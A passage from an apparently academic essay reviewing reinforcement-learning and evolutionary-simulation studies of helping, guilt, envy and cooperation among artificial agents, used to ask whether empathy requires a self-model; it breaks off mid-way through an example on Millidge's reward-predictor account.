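Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it will still be fed at the next step. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of going hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing in return, so it should eat, even if it sees that the partner is hungry. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's own drive by 0.5 × 2.94 ≈ 1.47, so it should pass the food.

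If the partner is already fed, passing the food only removes a 10% chance that the partner will go hungry. With coupling, that is worth 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15, less than the 0.29 the possessor gives up by not eating, so the possessor should eat. A hungry possessor should always eat, because relieving its own hunger is worth 2.94.

The game requires little sacrifice. At any coupling weight above 0.1, a fed possessor does better by feeding a hungry partner, since it gives up only protection against a small risk. A coupled possessor that cannot see its partner should pass food whenever the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. Two steps without food raise that chance to 19%, so such an agent should pass food often and roughly on a schedule.

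### What the agents learned

Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times, and the results fit the arithmetic.

| Version | Sees the partner's need | Partner's need counts as its own | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Seldom passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Seldom passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing whether the partner was hungry |
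| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food selectively, when the partner was hungry |

Only the two coupled versions kept both agents fed for long stretches. But nothing the affective version senses depends on its partner's hunger, so after training it feeds the partner by routine. It therefore fails the minimal condition that Newen's team set for empathy, which only the full version meets.

In the second game, the possessor walks along a row of five squares. The food is at one end and the trapped partner at the other, so helping takes several steps that bring the possessor no food. Energy now varies continuously, and an agent is worse off above its set point as well as below it. Again, only the coupled versions learned to feed the partner. The affective version fed it at many different energy levels, so the partner's drive varied widely.

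In the third game, two mobile agents share an open field. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move until the other brings it food, and accidents occasionally immobilise a healthy agent. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, but agents without coupling did not, even when they could see the other's energy. In one recorded run of coupled agents, one picks up a food pellet and carries it to its stranded partner, which can then move again.

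Yoshida and Man had already reported the same pattern in all three games in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They concluded that to help others, an agent needs some motive beyond keeping its own body in balance.

### A partner that cannot return the favour

That conclusion is too general for the evidence. In the first two games the partner cannot act, so it can never help the possessor in return for food. The game ends if the partner starves, but a well-fed possessor loses almost nothing when that happens, because it earns no reward for staying fed. An agent whose reward depends only on its own needs should ignore such a partner, however accurately it detects the partner's hunger.

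Selfish agents in the field had very little reason to help a stranded partner, even though each might later need rescuing itself. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1% of the same reward now, and a mobile agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. Accidents also happen only while both agents can move, so an agent with a stranded partner is safe from them until it rescues the partner.

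Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a much smaller agent that plans but does not learn, so that every step of its decision can be inspected. The agent predicts how each possible plan would affect its own internal state and picks the plan with the best score. Access to the partner's energy level made no difference without coupling. Sanyal points out that it could not have, because the partner's state can affect the score only through the coupling, which was set to zero.

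The smaller agent also better shows how much an agent can lose by helping. In a one-step game, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55, its partner starts with 0.20, and there is one item of food. If the agent eats the food, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44. Because passing leaves the agent with 0.25 less energy than eating, it passes the food only when the coupling weight reaches about 0.91.

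Sanyal then put the agents in a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. Coupled agents fetched the food and carried it to the partner. They stopped when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, although the planner and the available actions stayed the same. When staying alive took little energy, a weight of 0.25 was enough for helping, but when it took a medium or high amount, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available. A creature can therefore be strongly affected by another's need and still not help, so a rat that leaves its cagemate in a trap isn't necessarily indifferent to it.

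### Reading a partner's expression

So far, the coupled agents have received exact information about their partners' hunger. Animals have to work out how hungry others are from their cries, postures and faces. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a small fixed network computes from the agent's energy level. Both agents have the same network, on the assumption that members of a species express their states in similar ways.

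The possessor then trains a second network, which Yoshida and Man call a self-decoder, to estimate its own energy level from its own expression. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the estimate and the level it senses. The possessor then applies the self-decoder to the partner's expression, and the resulting estimate of the partner's energy replaces the true value in the coupled drive.

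This is close to the reuse described in step 3 of the argument from empathy to self-models. It also resembles Heyes's learned matching, with expressions in place of squeaks. The decoder is a self-model in a minimal sense, since it represents the agent's own energy and predicts it from outward signs. It doesn't have to distinguish whose energy it is estimating, because the simulation keeps the two agents' expressions separate.

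To find out how much the decoder matters, Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with decoders left in their random starting state. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived on the row of five squares, over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
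| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, sees the partner's expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The figures without coupling are about what one would expect if the partner got no food. An agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when it is more than one unit below its set point, so an agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps.

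Training the decoder clearly helped agents that had coupling and could also see their partner. With coupling alone, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Agents did about as well when they saw their partner's raw expression as when they saw the decoded energy. So they needed the self-decoder to make feeding a hungry partner rewarding, but not to recognise when to act, because they could learn from reward which expressions meant that a partner needed food.

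Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to extend survival as much as it did. Because this did not happen in the simpler food-sharing game, they suggest that it may be related to energy being continuous on the row of squares, and say that it needs further experiments. A random decoder may sometimes happen to give estimates that improve when the partner eats. Agents with such a decoder would learn to feed their partners while others would not, which would explain the wide intervals.

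In these games, neither rewarding an agent for meeting its own needs nor letting it know another's need produced helping. A minimal self-model made helping more effective, but the motive to help came from a coupling that Yoshida and Man built in, which made an agent's drive also depend on another's need. In animals, evolution might have provided such a coupling, or it might arise because what an animal learns about its own rewards generalises to others.

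The agents that read the partner's energy directly also show that helping does not require reuse, because they helped without a decoder. They don't quite show that a creature without a self-model can help, because every possessor senses its own energy and uses that reading to choose. This arguably counts as a minimal model of its own needs, and Sanyal's planner goes further by predicting its own future states.

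### Reading a rival's goals

A self-model that helps one agent feed another could also help it compete. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that infer another agent's goal by finding which goal would have made them act the same way. Each agent has a network that chooses an action based on the situation, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position and adjusts the guessed goal until the network's output matches what the other just did.

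In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each has a favourite colour that the other cannot see. Both receive the same reward:

(coins of one favourite)² + (coins of the other favourite)² − (coins of the third colour)².

Each agent therefore gains by collecting its companion's colour, if it can identify that colour. The self-modelling agents collected more coins of their companion's colour than of the unwanted colour. Agents with other designs collected the two colours about equally, even when they could predict half of their companion's moves.

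In another game, the agents need some of the same scarce ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. The self-modelling agents used their guesses about their opponents' goals to win about 75–80% of games against agents of the other designs. They used the same ability to cooperate in one game and compete in the other, depending on what Raileanu and colleagues rewarded, and it included no concern for the other agent.

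The experiments give some support to the claim that reusing one's own circuits is an easy way to understand others. The method needs no extra network, and the agents inferred the right goal and kept to it in roughly 60–80% of games. But the competing designs did not explicitly infer a goal, so the advantage could come from representing the other agent's goal, regardless of which network infers it. A fairer comparison would use a separate network, trained only on other agents, to infer the goal.

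An agent also needs experience before it can use its own policy to interpret a companion. In a third game, one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. An agent has to learn both jobs before its own policy helps it interpret the other, and the self-modelling agents had a smaller lead in this game. The rats that had never felt a shock reacted weakly when another rat was shocked, perhaps for a similar reason.

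### Guilt and envy as rewards

Engineers can also build in a social motive that has nothing to do with bodily need. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from economics in which an agent dislikes unequal outcomes. For agent i in a group of N, it is

U_i = r_i − [α ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

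where r_i is the agent's own reward, r_j is another agent's, and each sum runs over all the others. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. Since agents in a long game earn rewards at different moments, the formula uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

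Researchers tested the guilt penalty in a game where five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best by leaving it to the others. Purely selfish learners failed to cooperate, but in groups of agents with the guilt penalty, two of the five regularly cleaned the river. When the researchers delayed the penalty, it no longer helped. Guilt seems to have worked by penalising free-riding immediately, before the apple supply suffered.

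Guilty agents also gave away food when doing so could only reduce how much they ate. In a two-player test, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents did not press the button, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often.

Envy also produced cooperation, but through punishment. In a game where agents must avoid stripping an orchard bare, even one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. Each fine took 50 points from its target and one from the agent that imposed it, so the group lost many points to punishment. In another two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, though they gained none themselves.

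Guilt and envy differ from homeostatic coupling because they depend on comparing rewards. Two starving agents with equal rewards cause each other no guilt, and an agent can relieve its envy by making the other worse off. Agents that feel guilt are also easy to exploit, so guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group felt it. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such preferences in learning agents.

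Their agents had no special mechanism for understanding others, because the game showed each agent everyone's running total. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that information. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what others see and do, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. The design closely resembles the self-decoder, except that it estimates rewards from events instead of energy from expressions.

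In one game, five agents are in a room, and two can escape only if the other three pull a lever at the same time. An agent loses one point for each pull and earns ten for escaping, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever. Some of the agents that used their own reward predictor to estimate others' rewards reached the best total, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards.

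Experience mattered here too, because an agent that has never reached the open door cannot recognise the reward when another does. In one version of the method, the social motive therefore never developed. Mohamed and colleagues solved this by having the agent also estimate the other's prospects. In the river game, this estimate stopped agents from treating a cleaner as badly off just before the apples grew. Agents that disliked inequality then shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Agents that saw true rewards and wanted the others to do well collected more apples in total, but their poorest member got nothing.

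The same estimate caused problems when agents could see only part of the map. They misjudged other agents' prospects from unfamiliar views and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Cooperation then collapsed among the agents that disliked inequality.

An agent that uses itself as the standard may also wrongly assume that others share its tastes. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents that used themselves as the standard still shared more evenly than those that saw the true rewards. This was a mild test, because all the agents liked apples. If one agent's food were poisonous to another, the same method would lead a well-meaning agent to poison its companion.

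### Selfish agents that learn to cooperate

Selfish reward can still lead to cooperation. When others can respond to how an agent treats them, treating them well may increase its own reward. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

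Whether a player does better by cooperating depends on how much it values future rewards, which is measured by the discount factor γ. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If the other player will cooperate until first betrayed and then always defect, a player who always cooperates gets a discounted total of 3 ÷ (1 − γ), and one who defects from the start gets 5 + γ ÷ (1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives similar conditions for reinforcement learners, and finds that learning can steer selfish individuals towards cooperation if they value the future enough relative to short-term temptation.

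Agents that learn at the same time often get stuck in mutual defection, even when they would earn more reward by cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided this without adding any social reward. Their agents played 100 rounds per game, half the time against another learner and half the time against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adjust. Learners trained this way came to cooperate with one another.

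Weis and colleagues found that agents trained against many kinds of opponent learned to adapt to each one within a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, because a second agent, trained only against one of them, learned to manipulate it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training made them cooperate more.

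Weis's agents are a good counterexample to the idea that helpful behaviour always needs a built-in social motive. They are a weaker example of empathy, because each agent maximises only its own payoff and cooperates because of what the other will do. Neither has a state of need for the other to respond to. They would have no reason to feed the passive partner in Yoshida and Man's game.

It is unclear whether these agents model themselves. One type contains a network that predicts the whole course of play, including the agent's own actions, so it has at least a model of its own behaviour. The other type uses a standard learning method without an explicit predictor, and it also learned to cooperate. That favours Wagner's view that learning alongside others can produce social behaviour without a self-model, but nobody checked whether the second type had formed one.

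*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) builds more of the reciprocity into its agents. They still learn only from their own rewards, which include no social motive. But they use a model of the opponent to choose explicitly between cooperative and adversarial behaviour, and this makes reciprocity easier to learn. In the games tested, they cooperated about as well as agents designed to be fully cooperative, and sometimes better.

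Reciprocity gives an agent a reason to keep treating a good partner well, so it might lead to loyalty more readily than to empathy. Weis's experiment did not test this, because the agents could not choose whom to play or tell one learner from another. When the team gave them their opponent's type at the start, they no longer had to learn it during the game, and they went back to defecting. A test of loyalty would let agents recognise one another and choose their partners, then offer one of them a slightly higher payoff for playing with a stranger. An agent that only maximises its own payoff should accept the offer unless leaving would reduce its later payoff by more than it gained.

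## Simulated populations that evolve helping and favouritism

Wagner placed his learners in a virtual evolutionary landscape, where selection could shape their goals. In the food-sharing games, engineers made one agent's hunger matter to another. Researchers who simulate evolution leave more of this to selection. Agents that do well leave more copies, the copies sometimes mutate, and after many generations the researchers examine the survivors' behaviour. Some of these agents are simple enough that we can list everything inside them and easily check for a self-model.

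### Agents that help their own colour

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod built one of the simplest such populations for *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Their agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent has a visible tag in one of four colours and two inherited rules. One rule determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and the other whether it helps neighbours of a different colour. The agents cannot move, learn or remember.

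Every cycle, a newcomer with random traits settles on an empty square. Each agent then starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and meets its neighbours, of which there are at most four. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Each agent then reproduces with the resulting chance, and its offspring takes an empty square next to it, if there is one. The offspring inherits its parent's colour and both rules, each with a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

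An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours therefore has a 20% chance of reproducing (12 + 12 − 4). An agent that helps four neighbours and gets no help back has an 8% chance, which is lower than its chance of dying.

The table gives the average share of each type over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles.

| Type | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
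| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Without selection, each type would have made up about 25%. The shares changed little when Hammond and Axelrod doubled or halved the main settings, including the number of colours and how much helping reduced the helper's chance of reproducing.

### Why the helpers survive

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a costly act of help can spread. In the form given by *The inclusive fitness controversy*, natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if

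rb − c > 0,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is relatedness, roughly how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same trait. Relatives often have a high r, but anything that brings carriers of the trait together will raise it.

With a benefit of 0.03 and a cost of 0.01, helping spreads when relatedness, r, is greater than one third. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, offspring settle beside their parents, so agents live among relatives. This produces r, which Hammond and Axelrod did not set themselves.

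Tags let helping produce a net gain at a lower level of relatedness. Suppose that a quarter of an agent's neighbours are relatives with the same colour and rules, and that the rest are unrelated and equally likely to be any of the four colours. If the agent helps everyone, r is 0.25 and each act produces a net loss, since 0.25 × 0.03 − 0.01 = −0.0025. But about 57% of the neighbours of its own colour are relatives, since 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.57. Helping only neighbours of its own colour therefore produces a net gain of 0.57 × 0.03 − 0.01 ≈ 0.007 per act. On these assumptions, helping only one's own colour produces a net gain if more than one neighbour in nine is a relative, whereas helping everyone requires more than one in three.

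This calculation leaves out crowding. An agent that helps neighbouring relatives also helps them fill the empty squares its own offspring need, which can cancel some of the benefit of living among relatives.

Cooperation can evolve in this model without tags. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) reports that more cooperation evolved when the groups were removed, and that the original findings were sensitive to where offspring could settle. Local reproduction evidently makes neighbours related enough for helping to evolve without tags, and adding tags mainly lets agents refuse to help outsiders.

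An ethnocentric agent favours its own colour all its life and loses something each time it helps, so its behaviour fits the definition of group loyalty. It has three inherited traits and no self-model. The program compares the agents' colours, so an agent doesn't need to know its own. A red agent that inherited the rule "help red" would behave the same way. Rats can similarly favour a strain they grew up with without comparing it to themselves.

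However, the agent's loyalty is a fixed response to a colour and involves no emotion. The agent never responds to how its neighbour is doing, so it does not meet the minimal condition that Newen's team set for empathy.

### Robots that share food

Hammond and Axelrod's agents have one gene for each rule, but animal behaviour depends on many genes that affect one another. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested whether Hamilton's rule still holds in that case by evolving simulated versions of a small wheeled robot. In each group, eight robots looked for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. Each robot had six sensors feeding a network with 33 connections, and a separate gene set the strength of each connection. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept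 the reward for each item it delivered or gave it to the other seven.

The team varied relatedness by changing the number of clones in each group, and the cost c and benefit b by changing the value of kept and shared items. It tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination.

Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c ÷ b, and rare whenever r was smaller. For example, a kept item might be worth 1 point to the robot that delivered it, and a shared one 4 points to the rest of the group. At a relatedness of 0.5, the shared item then counts as 0.5 × 4 = 2 points for the sharer's genes, so sharing should spread. When r equalled c ÷ b, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, but the levels in different populations drifted far apart, as expected when sharing brings neither gain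 nor loss.

Simple versions of Hamilton's rule assume that genes have small, independent effects, which was not true of these robots. The team tested 4,000 robots from each of two treatments, and in almost 60% of them the effect of one mutation depended on a second gene. More than 40% of mutations changed foraging performance by over a quarter. The rule still predicted when sharing would evolve, so the result does not depend on one gene controlling generosity.

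The robots all looked alike and had no memory, so they could not recognise relatives or return favours. Waibel and colleagues point out that kin selection does not require sophisticated cognition. But they had built in the option to share, so all that had to evolve was when the robots used it.

An earlier experiment by the same group did not include that option. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an arena with small tokens that one robot could push and large ones that needed several. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which earned each robot the most. Related robots worked together on the large ones at some cost to themselves, so their altruism lay in which tokens they pushed.

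Robots can also evolve to be unhelpful. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, whether robots without memory evolved to help their partners depended on how closely related the two were. Robots paired with clones came to help often. Those paired with strangers evolved to avoid helping, and helped less than they did by accident when they could not see their partner.

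### Copying fear and feeling guilt

Emotional contagion needs another explanation, because an animal that catches another's fear does not necessarily help it. In *When is emotional contagion adaptive?* (2015), Nakahashi and Ohtsuki looked for conditions in which contagion benefits the animal that catches the emotion. According to Boise State University's *Emotional Contagion*, they compared the strategies of reacting independently, mimicking the other animal's behaviour and catching its emotion.

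In *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019) conclude that catching another animal's emotion is useful when both animals need to respond to the same thing in a similar way, but noise or differences between them make it hard to copy the behaviour exactly. For example, a rat that sees a squirrel run up a tree cannot follow it, but if the rat catches the squirrel's fear, it can run to its own burrow. The observer gains information, much as in Keysers and Gazzola's account of contagion as a warning of danger. The model requires neither concern for the other animal nor a self-model, but it assumes that animals have emotions they can catch.

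Guilt is more directly connected with helping. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues had players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma count their own transgressions. When the count reached a set threshold, a guilty player made amends, which lowered its payoff. Players that made amends regardless of their partner's attitude lost out to players without guilt. Cooperation could thrive when guilty players made amends only if a partner that had defected also made amends.

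A player that counts its own transgressions and uses the count to decide what to do has a self-model in a very thin sense. The modellers built this in, so the simulation shows when guilt can persist but not how a creature would come to keep such a count.

### Evolving what counts as reward

None of the agents described so far learns new ways to help during its lifetime. Wagner suggested combining learning with evolution, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) did in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They used the river and orchard games in which Hughes's earlier team had given agents guilt and envy, but let the social part of the reward evolve.

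An agent's total reward is what it earns in the game plus a social term. A tiny neural network calculates the social term from the recent rewards of all five players. For each player j, it receives a running total,

e_j (now) = 0.975 × e_j (one step ago) + r_j (now),

so a reward from about 27 steps ago counts for half as much as a new one. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers, which determine whether a neighbour's good fortune feels good, bad or neutral to the agent, so to speak.

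Learning and evolution work on different timescales. Within and between games of 1,000 steps, each agent learns by reinforcement how to get more total reward, treating the social term as given. Evolution begins only after at least four million steps, when the system starts replacing less successful reward networks with copies of more successful ones, changing their parameters slightly. Success means apples collected minus fines, excluding the social term, so a network that gives agents a high social reward while they collect few apples will die out.

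Wang's team varied which agents played together, and whether each agent had its own reward network or all the agents in a game shared one.

| Reward network | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points in the river game and 400 in the orchard |
| None | Cooperators play with cooperators | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better in the river game, moderately better in the orchard |
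| One per agent | Cooperators play with cooperators | Very good in both |
| Same for all five players | Random | About as good, and as good as hand-written guilt and envy |

Individual reward networks failed under random matching because evolution tended to favour selfish ones. An agent that is rewarded for its neighbours' success will clean the river for them, collect fewer apples than they do and leave fewer copies of its reward network. Cooperators that play together benefit from one another's cleaning. Sorting players did not help when their rewards had no social term, because the agents still learned to pursue only their own apples.

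In the shared setup, no agent in a game can have a more selfish reward function than the others, and a reward network succeeds when the whole group does. This solves the problem, but partly because the designers made evolution favour successful groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could stand for a cultural norm, which can spread separately from the people who hold it. Their agents also passed on what they had learned during their lives, which animals cannot do through their genes.

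A version that used the rewards other agents expected, rather than those they had recently received, did worse and was less stable. The agents' expectations were of little use until they had learned to predict rewards well.

The evolved motives differed between the games. In the river game, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, which is close to the coupling engineers built into the food-sharing agents. In the orchard, where others may take too much, the network evolved two large weights with opposite signs. This difference is a good reason to let evolution set the reward, because a designer might have used the same social motive in both games.

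Of all the evolved agents described here, these come closest to having a social emotion. How other agents fare triggers an internal signal that affects whether an agent cleans, eats or fines somebody, and the agent can learn new ways to respond. But a self-model is also hardest to rule out in these agents. They have memory, receive their own last action and reward as input, and learn to predict their future rewards. Wang's team did not check what else the agents represented about themselves. So although the coloured agents show that selection can produce loyal conduct without a self-model, this experiment cannot show that it can produce a social emotion without one.

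### Newer models of evolved and inherited motives

The agents in Wang's experiment knew one another's rewards exactly. Those of Mohamed and colleagues had to estimate them, but the team chose the social preferences by hand and tuned their strength. The outcome of this tuning depended on how the team measured success. Choosing the settings for the river game by total harvest produced agents that saw true rewards, and in these groups the two poorest of five did 96% of the cleaning. The team also tried a measure that falls towards zero if anyone is left with nothing, which produced agents that judged others by reference to themselves and shared the work. Wang's team selected reward networks by the group's total, so agents with the evolved motive won't necessarily treat every member kindly.

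*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds Hamilton's idea into the reward. Each learner receives its own reward plus its partner's, weighted by how similar their artificial genes are. Two agents that share three genes out of four give each other a weight of 0.75. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and defecting 1.75. Cooperation is better either way, so a learner that only maximises its total reward should cooperate. But this reward assumes the result of kin selection, so it does not show that this result would evolve.

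In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), concern for others evolves. Players choose rationally according to how they value the outcomes, and selection changes those values. Cooperation evolved in all types of two-player game with two options, without repeated meetings or reputations, because players came to value the outcomes in a way that made cooperating the best response to a cooperator. According to Mafessoni and Lachmann, earlier work by Akçay and colleagues found that concern for others is stable only when two individuals achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves separately. The 2025 model assumes perfect information, which real animals rarely have, so such concern may evolve less easily in nature than in the model.

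### Whether complex environments favour reuse

A defender of the argument from empathy to self-models can accept all these results but reply that the environments are too simple. A fixed rule works on a grid with four colours. In a richer environment, where others may be hungry, hurt or frightened for many reasons, evolution might favour animals that use themselves as a guide to understanding others, because this is simpler than having a separate rule for each case.

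Mafessoni and Lachmann's own model is the best evidence for this reply. In it, an observer sees another animal, the actor, respond to something, and does best by responding differently. For example, if the actor is fighting off an attacker, the observer should stay out of the fight and perhaps take the food. Some observers inherit fixed responses, and others learn their responses by watching. A third type, called simulators, runs what it sees through the circuits it would use in the actor's place and bases its response on the result.

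In the simplest case, animals already know how to react for themselves. If the environment changes about once in a lifetime, observers with fixed responses get 50% of the highest possible payoff. Those that learn by watching get pL ÷ (2 + pL), where p is the share of time they spend observing and L is how fast they learn. If p is 0.1 and L is 50, they get 71%. If there are five times as many situations to learn, L falls to 10 and they get only 33%. A simulator's payoff doesn't depend on the number of situations or the time spent observing, so simulators do best in a complex enough environment.

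Individual differences make simulation less reliable, because an animal that reasons from its own case will misjudge one that reacts differently. Even when individuals differed in half their responses, simulators did best in changeable environments with little opportunity to observe others. Differences also slow learning by observation, because there is more to learn.

An observer that simulates the actor's response can trigger the same response in itself, and may then join the fight. This side effect looks like emotional contagion. Evolution could strengthen the inhibition that prevents it, but too much inhibition would also suppress responses the animal needs when it is in trouble itself. In the examples tested, populations settled at a level of inhibition where observers accidentally copied the actor in 0.5–2% of interactions, although doing so harmed them.

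In the account so far, simulators use what they learn for their own benefit, often at the actor's expense. Mafessoni and Lachmann think empathy arose when kinship and other indirect benefits favoured using simulation to help others. In their model, relatedness increased copying only when copying helped the actor a lot relative to the observer's loss, compared with how much the observer's self-interested response hurt the actor relative to the observer's gain.

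The model supports the claim that reusing one's own circuits can be the easiest way to understand others, which is step 3 of the argument. But the modellers supplied the simulating strategy, including the simulators' ability to translate what they see of another's situation into their own terms. Real animals have to acquire that ability. If they learn it by associating their own squeaks with their own pain, as Heyes proposes, they need experience too, and simulators would lose some of their advantage.

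A simulator also doesn't need much of a self-model. It reuses links between situations and actions, without needing to represent its own feelings or know itself as an individual. It does need some self–other distinction, so that it doesn't act on the responses it simulates for the actor. In the model, that distinction is just a difference in strength. Simulated responses are usually weaker than the animal's own, and only activity above a threshold leads to action.

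## A reward predictor that carries over from self to other

Mafessoni and Lachmann gave their simulators the ability to apply their own responses to another's situation. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, argues that any brain that learns to predict reward will tend to develop something similar, and so react to others' pleasure and pain as if they were its own. If he is right, empathy needs neither a special adaptation nor a rich self-model.

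### How the response carries over

Millidge starts from a problem facing every reward learner with a complicated brain. The brain's world model, its learned picture of its situation, can be in an enormous number of states, but its reward signals are few and simple, such as pain or the taste of food. An animal can't experience the reward for every possible state, so it learns a reward predictor from the states it has been in and uses it to guess the reward for the rest.

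The reward predictor's estimate for a state depends on which other states the world model represents similarly. Millidge expects it to represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" similarly, because a brain with separate concepts for itself and for others would need about twice the storage and experience. A predictor that has learned to predict negative reward for the first state will then predict some negative reward for the second, even if the animal's reward function is entirely selfish.

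Millidge would expect to find cells that respond both to an animal's own pain and to another's, like those in the rat cingulate. He compares them to cells that respond to an object wherever it appears in view. He also says his theory is very similar to the perception–action model, except that he thinks the match between self and other arises from ordinary learning and did not have to evolve separately.

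He traces each of the three forms of empathy to a different source. Perspective-taking comes from the world model alone, because tracking what others want and believe helps predict their behaviour. It supplies no motive to help, and a perfectly selfish planner would be good at it. Empathic concern comes from the reward predictor. Emotional contagion comes from a separate predictor, mainly in the amygdala, that learns which situations lead to flinching, pain or a racing heart, and sets off these reactions in advance.

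The theory predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals, and in birds, whose brains divide functions in a similar way. Millidge cites rats that will not press a lever for food if it shocks another rat, but most of the rats in that experiment did not clearly switch away from the lever that gave the shock. The theory also predicts more empathy for those who resemble oneself. People do report more empathy for species more closely related to us, but the white rats raised in hooded litters mostly freed hooded rats, so familiarity must sometimes matter more than resemblance.

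If empathy is a by-product of predicting reward, as Millidge proposes, people who lack it should also have trouble with other things that depend on the same predictors. He points out that psychopaths often have blunted emotions, take excessive risks and learn poorly from punishment, and that many have an abnormal amygdala. This fits his account, though an underactive amygdala could also impair empathy and learning from punishment through separate mechanisms.

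### The chocolate objection

In the comments on Millidge's post, Steven Byrnes objected that a selfish learner would soon correct this mistake. Suppose an animal gets a reward only when it eats chocolate itself. At first it may also expect a reward when it sees someone else eat chocolate. But it gets nothing each time this happens, so it will adjust its predictions until it no longer expects one.

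A very small learner shows how, using invented numbers. It notices two features of a situation, "chocolate is eaten" and "I eat it", each of which is 1 when true and 0 when false. Its prediction is

predicted reward = w₁ × (chocolate is eaten) + w₂ × (I eat it).

After each event, the predictor computes its error, which is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. It then adds a fixed fraction of that error to the weight of every feature that was present. Both weights start at zero, and eating chocolate brings a reward of 1.

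As long as the learner experiences only its own eating, the two features always occur together, so their weights rise equally and stop at 0.5 each, where they add up to the correct prediction of 1. When someone else eats, only the first feature is present, and the learner predicts a reward of 0.5, which is the carry-over Millidge describes.

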